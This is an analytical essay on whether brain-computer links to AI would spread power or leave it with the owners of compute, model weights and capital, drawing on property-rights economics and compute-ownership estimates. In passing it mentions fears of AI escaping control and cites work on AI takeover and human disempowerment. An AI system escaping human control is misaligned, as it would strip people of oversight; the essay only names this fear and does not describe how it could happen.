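# Ownership of compute and capital versus individual cognitive augmentation as sources of power

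## The claim that merging with AI would spread power

Cognitive augmentation means using technology to improve what a person can think, learn or do. Its most ambitious form is neural coupling, which links a brain directly to an AI model through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both. Some of the technologists who fund these devices expect AI to become the main source of power, and they think joining people to it would keep that power from concentrating in a few companies and governments. Critics reply that power over AI comes from owning the models, the compute that trains and runs them (computing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers), and the capital that pays for both. On this view, a brain link would let a person use these things without giving that person ownership of them.

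### The argument in its proponents' words

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. In a 2018 interview excerpted in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said its long-term aim was symbiosis with AI, to bring about "a sort of democratization of intelligence". He feared that otherwise governments and large corporations would monopolize intelligence in a purely digital form.

The fuller argument appeared a year earlier, in the last part of Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay for which the blog's author, Tim Urban, interviewed Musk. Musk takes for granted that AI will far surpass people and that nobody will stop its development. He sees two dangers, that a small group monopolizes the power of AI or that the AI itself escapes control. His answer to both is that people should become part of the AI. He compares the situation to Superman, who is a problem if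 he is the only one of his kind and has a dictator's character, but not if everyone comes from Krypton. The obstacle is bandwidth. A person with a phone puts out information slowly, with two thumbs, and Musk thinks an AI that has to wait for that input will go on without it. A fast enough link would make the AI feel like a layer of one's own mind. Eventually, he envisions "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes who, collectively, make decisions about the future".

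That plan also included OpenAI, then a nonprofit, which Musk and Sam Altman had set up. As Urban tells it, the laboratory would publish its advances so that thousands of others could build powerful AI too. In the 2017 argument, the open laboratory was the answer to who would own the technology, and the implant would let people use what the laboratory produced. OpenAI now has a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit form. It sells access to its best models but keeps their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to itself, so the political argument now rests on the implant alone.

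Altman's argument for merging was different. In *The Merge* (2017), he called it "probably our best-case scenario" because two species that both want to be dominant will end up in conflict. That argument doesn't address how merging would distribute power among people. More recently, Altman (2026) did discuss the distribution of power in *Our principles*, writing that it can be held by a handful of companies that control superintelligence or decentralized among people, and that he prefers the second. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promise everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Altman repeated his worry about control by a few in a podcast interview in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He also co-founded, in a personal capacity, the brain-interface company Merge Labs,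 which raised $252 million in January, according to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI joined the round, explaining in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that such interfaces will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI".

Musk's reported remarks in 2026 had a different emphasis. In June he promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities", according to The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026). In October he repeated his old warning that humanity may be only the "biological bootloader" of machine intelligence, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control, but he now allowed that this could count as a success, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). In December he predicted that superintelligence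 would exceed the combined intellect of all humanity, even if there were trillions of people, according to Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*. That forecast fits poorly with the symbiosis plan, because if the machine part does nearly all the thinking, it is hard to see what the human part contributes to those collective decisions.

The most developed current version of the distribution argument does not involve implants. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published it in August 2026 as Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He told an interviewer in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that one way to get both individual empowerment and checks and balances is to "put the technology in everybody's hands". Each person would have an agent, an AI that carries out tasks for them, which they could reach by phone, glasses or any other device. Zuckerberg argues that if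 only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when the richer side often has the better counsel.

### The premises and the objection

Put together from these sources, with the implant back in, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI will exceed human ability by a wide margin, and nobody will prevent this.
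2. Ability at that level gives power to whoever directs it.
3. Left alone, a few companies and governments will direct it, or the AI will direct itself.
4. Ordinary people can direct AI only if information passes between them and it fast enough, and only a brain link is fast enough.
5. Everyone who wants such a link will be able to have one.
6. Billions of linked people will each direct AI toward their own ends, and will check one another and the institutions above them.
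7. Therefore the power that a few would have held will lie with the many.

The claim about bandwidth is weaker than it looked in 2017, since augmentation without surgery already exists. Musk told Axios that phones and computers form a "tertiary layer" on people's thinking, and for Altman a close friendship with a chatbot would count as a merge. Vance's profile of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, in *The Merge* describes an implant that lets a paralyzed man move a cursor by thought. Vance notes that other people reach AI through chat windows and agents. An agent can work for hours on one typed sentence, so typing speed doesn't limit that kind of use much. The more work a person can hand over in a single request, the less a faster channel adds. Most of what the argument asserts about power should already hold, to some degree, for people who use assistants and agents, so it can be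 tested without waiting for better implants.

Those who expect everyone to get a link usually argue that people will hardly be able to refuse one. D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that holdouts would give in as they did with the smartphone, according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He may be right, but a device that people can hardly refuse also puts its supplier in a strong position, which leads to the main objection.

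The objection is that linking billions of people to AI doesn't by itself give them power. A brain link changes what a person can do, but not who owns the chips, models and capital. Critics of Zuckerberg's essay have made this point most sharply, and it applies equally to implants. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that if every personal superintelligence runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licenses, Meta is handing out access, and that a balance of power among the users of a system is different from a balance of power over the system. "This is home ownership in a company town," he writes, quoted in Shimabukuro (2026). Daly's *The Future is for Everyone*, a reply to Zuckerberg that reuses his title, lists what Meta would keep: the infrastructure, the updates, the rules and the devices. On brain implants, the columnist Parmy Olson thinks that whether the hybrid serves its user or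 feeds on them depends largely on "who controls the interface".

Urban argues in his essay that people build AI as an extension of themselves, and that "extensions of the people by definition belong to the people". But an extension need not belong to the person it extends, just as a rented wheelchair belongs to the rental firm and not to its user. The argument therefore also has to assume that people who direct an AI through a link will still be able to direct it when the owner of the chips and the weights does not want them to. None of the argument's proponents states this assumption.

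### How an AI service works

Whether that premise is plausible depends on where the AI physically is and who handles it. A developer starts with a model whose weights are random numbers. Training software has the model predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months, over a large part of everything people have written. Further training on graded answers and tasks teaches the model to follow instructions. The result is a file that, for the largest models, holds hundreds of billions of numbers or more and doesn't change until the developer trains the model again.

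The developer loads copies of the file onto groups of chips in a data center, which it may own or rent. A user's device sends each request there over the internet. The operator's software checks the account, adds the operator's standing instructions, and passes the request to an available group of chips. In a process called inference, the chips run the request through the weights and produce the answer piece by piece, and the answer is sent back to the user's device. An agent repeats this process in a loop. The model outputs a proposed action, such as opening a web page, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs the next action. Each turn uses more compute.

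A brain-computer interface would replace the keyboard and the screen in this chain. The rest would stay in the data center, partly for physical reasons. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a single chip in a training cluster draws more than thirty times that, according to *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* (2026). A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, will not fit inside a skull soon. The AI in Musk's plan, as Wait But Why describes it, is "cloud-based". So the operator decides which version of the model answers a linked user, how long it may work, what it must refuse, what records to keep and what to charge. The exception is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the file. Anyone with enough hardware can run it without going through an operator, but they still have to own or rent that hardware.

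### Ability, access and ownership

Ability, access and ownership are distinct here, though proponents tend to conflate them. Ability is what a person can do. Access is permission to use an asset that someone else owns. Ownership is title to the asset, including the right to decide whatever contracts and laws leave open.

A tax lawyer whose implant gives her a fast link to a frontier model can finish in an hour what used to take her a week. She may own the implant, but her access to the model depends on a contract with the provider, and the weights and chips belong to others. If the provider retires the model or closes her account, she loses most of her new ability that day and keeps only what she has learned in the meantime, whereas her university can't take back what it taught her. The augmentation that Musk and Altman have in mind produces ability that can be revoked, and the better it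 works, the more she stands to lose. Ownership doesn't depend on ability at all, since a shareholder in the provider can vote on who runs it without ever having written a line of code.

Access to AI still has value without ownership. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. A farmhouse gained light and a water pump whether or not the family had a share in the power station, but the comparison cannot show that the family gained any say over the utility. Ability can also turn into ownership. Zuckerberg expects people to start businesses without raising money or building large teams, and some of those people will end up with capital, though how often is an empirical question.

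OpenAI has partly conceded this in its own statements. "That is why access matters," Altman and Pachocki write, directly after praising a broad distribution of power, though they add that public oversight and open ecosystems matter too. In the April statement, Altman says more plainly that everyone must have access and that key decisions about AI must also go through democratic processes, not rest with the laboratories alone. He also acknowledges that OpenAI may at some point have to trade some of its users' empowerment for more resilience. That may well be prudent, but the company expects to make that decision itself, and using its products gives people no power to make it.

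### What kind of power

The word "power" is similarly ambiguous. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. Bales takes the second sense from the political scientist Robert Dahl (1957). In this dispute, political power is power-over applied to collective decisions, meaning the ability to get the law, budget or appointment one wants despite opposition.

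Bales matches these senses with three ways of losing power. In domination, someone holds illegitimate power over you. In incapacitation, you lose the capacity to build a good life for yourself. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Bales is writing about AI systems taking power, but the distinctions also separate the two fears behind the merge argument. A merge could save humanity from disenfranchisement even if only ten people merged, because on Bales's definition humanity would keep its influence even under a single human dictator. So the case for merging as a defense against rogue AI could be sound without supporting the claim that merging spreads power among people.

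A working link clearly raises power-to. Its effect on power-over is harder to judge because power-over is relative. If everyone's abilities double, everyone can do more, but nobody gains on anyone else. Zuckerberg's example of lawyers is the best reply to this. If a tenant who could never afford a lawyer and a landlord who always could both get the same superhuman one, the tenant gains on the landlord. That is a real shift of power toward the weaker side, but it lasts only while the lawyers stay equal. On crime and terrorism, Zuckerberg's reassurance is that the defenders will have more compute and so will get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". A landlord who buys more compute than the tenant would gain the same advantage.

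Suppose the tenant's quarrel is with the company that runs the lawyer. Every argument the tenant prepares passes through the company's machines, under its rules. The company may never take advantage of this, but Bales notes that, on one understanding of domination, the ability to do so is enough. Still, power-over does not always disempower people. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who sets the team's training and positions with the players' consent and for their benefit. Nobody would accuse the coach of dominating them. An AI provider could have a similar relationship with its users. One plausible test of legitimacy that Bales mentions is whether the holder could use the power against the interests of the people under it, or without answering to them. For an AI provider, the answer depends on what its users could do if it used its power in either of these ways.

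## How owning a needed asset gives power over its users

No contract covers everything that might happen, and much of an owner's power comes from deciding the cases that contracts leave out. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, use the example of a publisher who has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. Suppose the book sells better than expected and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract doesn't mention. Whoever owns the press decides whether that run happens. Grossman and Hart use the term "residual right of control" for this right to decide what contracts and laws leave open.

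The printer and the publisher can both profit from the extra print run, so they will probably agree on it. But the publisher has no press and the printer can refuse, so the printer gets a larger share of the profit than it would if the publisher owned the press. In this example, ownership affects how the profit is divided but not how many books are printed.

A contract for an AI service leaves more unsettled than a print order does, because nobody can list today what they will want from a model in three years. The provider decides whatever the contract doesn't cover, and it can't easily commit to using these residual rights gently because, as Grossman and Hart point out, they are by definition powers that nobody could spell out in advance. A provider can promise never to sell a user's records, since both sides know what that would mean, but it can't make an enforceable promise about a conflict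 that neither side has thought of.

### The right to exclude

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership solely as the right to exclude others from an asset. They show how this right gives the owner authority over people who need the asset. Workers who need a machine will act partly in the interest of whoever will decide whether they can keep using it. In their model, the boss never has to give an order because the workers anticipate what she wants. Hart and Moore regard this as a simplification, but it plausibly describes someone whose livelihood depends on an account that another party can close.

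Owners can also use exclusion more effectively than customers can, because an owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest. A customer who dislikes how a firm behaves can only drop the whole firm, including its machines and staff. Users of an AI service are in the customer's position, since they can't dismiss the managers and keep the model. Giving them a share of the profits wouldn't change that. Hart and Moore distinguish control over an asset from a claim on what it earns, and a person can hold one without the other.

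The main example in "Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" is set on a yacht. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich passenger and is useful nowhere else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later has to bargain with both the skipper and the passenger. An equal three-way split gives him 80, which is less than the training cost, so he doesn't train and all three lose. Economists call this problem hold-up. If the chef or the passenger owns the yacht, they can hire another skipper and split the 240 equally between them. The chef then gets 120, which covers the training cost. An implant user who spends a year learning to think with one provider's model takes the same risk, because she has to commit the year before she knows what terms she will get.

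*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds a hold-up problem in the use of ordinary AI agents. In their model, a user sends an agent into her account on a platform to do things she is already allowed to do there by hand. If the platform can bar the agent at will, it can wait until the user and the agent's developer have put work into the setup and then demand a larger share. The user and developer foresee this and invest less. The platform's veto over one way of using the account is enough to weaken the user, even though she keeps the account.

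### Access and dependence

In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Rajan and Zingales (1998) propose another source of power: access to a critical resource. A firm decides who may work closely with a resource it can't do without. People who get that access and specialize in the resource gain power because the firm would struggle without them. Rajan and Zingales argue that access can motivate people better than ownership, because it gives power mainly to those who make the right investment and because owning an asset can discourage people from specializing. This is probably economic theory's best support for the merge argument, because it shows how people could gain power from something they don't own.

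Rajan and Zingales's best-known case, from their later paper *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, is the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. In their account, institutional investors worried about the agency's direction and tried to rein in its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, through his pay. According to *Talent in Distressed Firms*, fund managers who held 30% of the company vetoed a generous package for him. He and his brother Charles left, and several senior executives and key accounts went with them. The shareholders still owned everything they had before, but a sizeable part of the business was gone. Colleagues and clients had grown used to working with Saatchi and would have been much less productive without him.

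Hart and Moore's theory can accommodate this. They write that in a firm with no assets besides its people, it is unclear what a boss would have authority over, since nobody can own a worker's skills "in the absence of slavery". So the disagreement is mostly about which kind of firm one has in mind, and a useful test is what remains when the people leave. An advertising agency is left with a name and some desks, whereas a data center with a trained model can keep answering requests, at least for a while. Saatchi kept his talent when he left, but the tax lawyer with the implant would lose most of hers because it runs on the provider's chips. The people in the AI industry who most resemble Saatchi are its leading researchers, not its users.

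Rajan and Zingales thought that power was moving toward people like Saatchi, because easier finance let them leave and buy the same equipment elsewhere. They cite a finding that 71% of the companies on a list of young, fast-growing firms had founders who exploited an opportunity that came from a previous employer. Only people who can afford to replace the assets they leave behind can do this.

A simpler idea from sociology underlies both theories. Emerson (1962) argues in *Power-Dependence Relations* that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Dependence rises with how much you want what the other party provides and falls with how easily you can get it elsewhere. Power therefore belongs to a relationship rather than a person. Emerson's example of a monopoly is a lender that a whole community of home builders relies on for capital. The builders can't simply stop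 needing capital, so they would welcome a second lender.

Emerson argues that power can extend beyond the matter in which the dependence arises. He notes that someone who depends on another person for love and respect might let that person draw them into crime. By the same reasoning, a user who depends on a provider for her work might give way to it on a political question unrelated to her work. This is one way ownership of compute could become power over people, and it requires only that the user have a lot to lose.

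### The Shapley value

Providers and users depend on each other, since a provider without users earns nothing. Hart and Moore use a rule called the Shapley value to work out how parties will divide what they produce together. If the parties entered a room one at a time, each arrival could add to what those already there can produce. Each party's share, its Shapley value, is the average amount its arrival adds across all possible orders, with every order equally likely.

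Take a person who makes 10 alone and 100 with the owner's compute, and suppose the compute makes nothing without her. If she enters first, she adds 10 and the owner then adds 90. If the owner enters first, it adds nothing and she then adds 100. On average she gets 55 and the owner gets 45. With only two parties, the rule amounts to a simple formula:

share = own outside option + ½ × (joint output − both outside options)

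A party's outside option is what it would get if it walked away from the deal. The user's outside option is 10, the owner's is zero, and they split the remaining 90 equally.

Now suppose an implant doubles what she can make with the compute, from 100 to 200, but leaves what she can make without the compute at 10. She gets 105 and the owner gets 95. Each gains 50, although the owner did nothing. If she instead learns a skill that raises her solo output from 10 to 50 while the joint output stays at 100, she gets 75 and the owner's share falls from 45 to 25. In this example she earns more with the implant than with the skill, but only the skill raises her income at the owner's expense.

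The owner's outside option matters just as much. Suppose AI improves while her ability stays the same. If the compute can now make 60 without her, she gets 25 and the owner gets 75. If it can make 90 without her, the two produce no more together than they would apart, so she gets only the 10 she could have made alone and the owner gets 90.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe how an owner might gain power over the people who need its asset. A café manager knows her neighborhood's tastes, and if she also owns the shop and the ovens, she can still profit from that knowledge when talks with the franchise company fail. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that such knowledge can't be moved to a central office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI can increasingly move it by extracting what people know from sales data, transcripts and records of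 their work, which turns it into an asset that headquarters can own. Their early example is the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a central computer system to prescribe when each shop should mix dough, bake, and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level."

In the basic model, with two managers and a headquarters, central ownership is sure to produce more in total when λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value she could get on her own. If she can get none of it, any gain from coordination is enough. If she can get half, coordination has to multiply the value by more than 2.5 for this to be certain. Knowledge that only a manager held used to work against centralization, but it no longer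 does once headquarters has a copy. An expert who works through an implant all day could be supplying the records that train the provider's model to replace her.

### When everyone has the same ability

Now suppose the owner faces n interchangeable people instead of one. Nobody can produce anything alone, but any one of the people can produce the 100 with the owner's compute. The owner adds 100 unless it enters the room first, so it gets 100n/(n+1). A person adds 100 only if she enters second, right after the owner, so she gets 100/(n(n+1)).

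With one person, the owner and that person each get 50 points out of 100. With two people, the owner gets 66.7 and each person gets 16.7. With nine, the owner gets 90 and each person gets 1.1, and with 99, each person gets about a hundredth of a point. As the number of people grows, each person has less leverage, the ability to change another party's decision by threatening to withhold something it needs. If one of the nine leaves, she loses her whole share, while the owner's share falls only from 90 to 88.9.

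Augmenting everyone could strengthen the owner of an asset they all need, which is the most serious theoretical problem for the claim that it would spread power. Suppose only one person can do the work, and then an implant lets eight others do it too. The eight, who had nothing before, gain a little, but the first person falls from 50 to 1.1 and the owner rises from 50 to 90. People are now more equal among themselves but weaker against the owner. Access of the kind Rajan and Zingales describe therefore gives power only while few people have it.

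However, this result assumes that there is only one 100 to earn. If the compute can serve everyone, and each person's work adds another 100 regardless of how many others are working, each person gets 50 for any n. If there are only k such jobs for n people, each person gets 100 × k(k+1)/(2n(n+1)). With 100 people, that is 40.5 each for 90 jobs, but only 12.6 for 50 jobs. So the objection is strong where augmented people compete for the same compute, customers or offices, and weak where they do new things that don't crowd one another out.

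### Unions, rival owners and owning the compute

Emerson lists four ways to correct an unequal relationship. The weaker party can want the thing less, find another source, make the stronger party value what it gets in return, or combine with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. Combining, finding another source and owning the compute are all easy to add to the example with nine people.

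| Arrangement | Owner gets | Each of the nine gets |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, everyone bargains alone | 90 | 1.1 |
| Two competing owners, everyone bargains alone | 40.9 each | 2.0 |
| One owner, union of eight, one outsider | 66.7 | 2.1 per member, 16.7 for the outsider |
| One owner, union of all nine | 50 | 5.6 |
| The nine own the compute jointly, by majority vote | nothing | 11.1 |

A complete union raises each person's share fivefold without making anyone more capable, because the owner can no longer replace one person with another. But one outsider who can also do the work cuts the union's total from 50 to 16.7 and earns as much as its eight members together. Each member would therefore rather be the outsider, so a real union has to keep its members through rules or solidarity, which are not in the model.

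A second owner nearly doubles what each of the nine people gets, but each still gets little because they compete with one another. A second owner helps more when the person is hard to replace. In the first example, a rival with equally good compute raises her share from 55 to 70 and leaves 15 for each owner. The Shapley value may understate her gain. If the owners bid against each other until one gives up, she ends up with all 100. Interchangeable people who bid against each other in the same way would end up with nothing.

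But a second owner helps the user only if it competes with the first. If one company owns the chips, another owns the model weights, and the user needs both, she gets 40 and each company gets 30, which is worse for her than dealing with a single owner. Hart and Moore conclude more generally that assets that are useless apart should have a common owner, while a merger between competing traders tends to hurt whoever deals with them. The number of companies in an AI supply chain is therefore a poor guide to users' leverage unless we know which companies can substitute for each other.

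Owning the compute changes the split most. If the person in the first example owns it, she makes 100 alone and the former owner has nothing to bargain with, though she now has to pay for the hardware. Owning less compute would also help her. With a smaller machine and an open-weight model that let her make 70 alone, she would get 85 of the 100 even if she kept using the provider's better system every day, because she could fall back on her own.

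### What the model leaves out

The exact figures shouldn't be taken too seriously, but their direction is more reliable. Hart and Moore note that most of their results hold under other ways of dividing the gains, including one that favors better negotiators. In the simplest cases, the results require only that a person's share of a fixed gain shrinks as she needs more people's consent.

Other assumptions are harder to defend. Hart and Moore assume that the parties know what each can produce, bargain at no cost and always agree, so nobody in their model strikes or gets cut off, although both happen in practice. They also ignore limits on wealth, so anyone who would make the best use of an asset can find the money to buy it. This is especially unrealistic for compute, and it makes personal ownership look easier than it is.

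Law and force limit ownership too. Grossman and Hart say that an owner holds all rights over an asset except those given away voluntarily or taken by the government "or some other party" by force. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticizes such theories for assuming that residual control rights are perfectly enforced. A developer whose weights leak still legally owns them, but can no longer keep others from running the model.

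A legislature can also shift residual control without transferring any property. Zhang and Xu propose that a platform should have to admit any agent that meets a set standard, though it could still refuse those that don't. The standard could require, for instance, that the user has authorized the agent and can revoke that authorization, and that others can audit what the agent does. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) counts taxation and collective bargaining among the things that decide whether higher productivity ends up as wages or as profit.

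But law can also strengthen owners. Lobel (2015) describes how noncompete clauses and similar restrictions turn people's knowledge into a kind of "cognitive property". In the first example, a clause that stops the person from working on her own cuts her outside option from 10 to zero and her share from 55 to 50. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, argues that firms with more market power have more ability and more need to gain political power. If so, the owner can use its share of one bargain to influence the legal rules for the next.

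Loyalty is the hardest thing to fit into this account. Rajan and Zingales attribute the loyalty of a firm's "loyal core" of employees to the high cost of moving elsewhere. Owners can raise that cost. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) shows how firms can use bonus pools and equity that vests over time to pay the remaining staff more when others leave, which makes a mass departure less likely. None of this explains why some people stay or leave out of conviction. A threat to leave is also more credible when the person making it cares about something other than pay.

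In Emerson's theory, authority depends on the support of other people. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty backs the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. An AI company's control over its data centers likewise depends on engineers who carry out its instructions and courts that uphold its ownership. Even a government that seized a data center by force would need people willing to run it.

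## Who owns the chips, data centers and models

Chip makers, data center owners, model developers and investors each own part of what an AI service needs, and no single company owns all of it. Governments have authority over all these groups. By Emerson's reasoning, the owners of the parts that are hardest to replace should have the most power.

### Chip makers

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei are the other large designers. When chips are scarce, a designer decides who gets them first and at what price. After the sale, the buyer decides what to run on them, so a designer's power comes mostly from controlling future sales.

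Chip designers also rely on suppliers. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, describes a strained supply of the advanced logic, memory and packaging that go into every leading chip. Memory alone accounts for 63% of component costs, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Chip designers also depend on their biggest customers. Nvidia told investors that five companies brought in slightly more than half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. A customer that can design its own chips has an alternative to buying them, as Google does with its TPUs. Epoch AI found that these chips are the reason Google owns more compute than anyone else.

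### Data center owners

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter of the world total, or around 5 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 processor, so a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3.

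A data center owner decides whether to use its chips or rent them out, and to whom. Google assigned about half of its AI compute to its cloud business in 2025, though that half also runs Google's own models for business customers.

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates how many each maker sold, mainly from the maker's revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and Huawei's to China. For Nvidia's chips, it starts from what Nvidia has said about its largest customers, splits that share using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each customer's capital spending. For example, analysts' figures put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised this to about 13% for 2025 because, at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part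 of Meta's fast-growing investment, which seemed wrong. Epoch AI repeats the whole calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, then uses the median as its estimate and the spread to show the uncertainty.

The estimates are good enough to show which owners are large, but small differences between them mean little. Epoch AI uses "ownership" loosely to mean control of the chips, even where outside investors own part of the data center. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by around 5%. The error probably explains why an earlier Epoch AI post put the hyperscalers' share at only about two-thirds.

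The series stops at the end of 2025 because the next quarter's figures were not final when Epoch AI did the analysis. It is hard to tell which way the share has moved since. Nvidia's growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Some of these may not belong to Google, since Broadcom had planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

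Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling is unlikely to raise that share much. One estimate for 2024 is a little over 100,000 smuggled chips, and closing the gap would take millions.

### Developers that rent

A model developer decides who may use its model and whether to publish the weights, even if it doesn't own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

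| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

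Together the five used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million that were probably running at the time under the main scenario in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The estimates differ in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI used to estimate its number of chips. The figure for Anthropic is more doubtful because it rests largely on a memo OpenAI sent investors about its rival's capacity. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how the parent company divides its chips between frontier models and other uses, such as choosing which ads to show.

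Cloud companies own "virtually all" of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Two of the most influential AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, own almost no compute, which weakens the claim that power over AI comes from owning it. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, and in 2026 it was still spending heavily to catch up. Microsoft and Amazon also own a lot of compute, but their internal labs appear to be much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. By May 2026, SpaceX had agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, even though SpaceX had a competing model.

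The renters still own the weights of models that customers want, and they employ the people who can build the next ones. Meta spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, which suggests that chips are worth little without such people. The renters also have revenue to spend on compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. The company spent about two dollars on compute and infrastructure for every dollar it earned in the first half of 2025, but only 55 cents a year later, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

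They can also make suppliers compete for their business. OpenAI has signed contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Google, Amazon and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specializes in AI. OpenAI is hard to replace, and in the bargaining example, a second owner of compute helped the user most when she was hard to replace.

Even so, data center owners take a good share of the money made from the models they host. When a cloud company sells Anthropic's models to its own customers, Anthropic reportedly gives it about half of the gross margin. OpenAI used to receive only 20% of the revenue when Microsoft hosted its models, though Microsoft paid for the compute. OpenAI has received none of that revenue since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026.

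Long contracts also bind the renter. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276 billion or more whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and Anthropic would still have to pay if demand fell.

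Short contracts carry the opposite risk. By November, Anthropic had two agreements with SpaceX worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, note that SpaceX could give notice before the capacity meant to replace SpaceX's data centers is ready. This is a very large hold-up problem, and it may be one reason Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found in the same filing.

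OpenAI has told investors that its compute gives it a large advantage over Anthropic, according to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Both companies rent their hardware, so the advantage comes from having secured more of it for longer, not from owning it.

The claim about compute is therefore too narrow. Power comes from controlling something scarce that others in the chain need, and model weights can serve as well as a data center. But this does little for the implant user, who has only an account. Anthropic can manage with rented compute because it has several suppliers, a product they want to resell, and about $117 billion from its stock market listing in November.

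### Investors and votes

Investors decide whether the next data center gets built, but they don't necessarily get a say in how the company runs it. Hart and Moore's distinction between controlling an asset and having a claim on its earnings applies to shares too, because a company can issue some shares with more votes than others. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public holds the other 90, with one vote each, the founder has a majority, 100 of the 190 votes, but receives only a tenth of any dividend.

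Such arrangements are common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

Anthropic has gone further and separated voting power from financial stake almost completely. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no right to profits, while all the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%. Anthropic warns buyers of ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of that stock and still have a say in how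 the group votes its special share.

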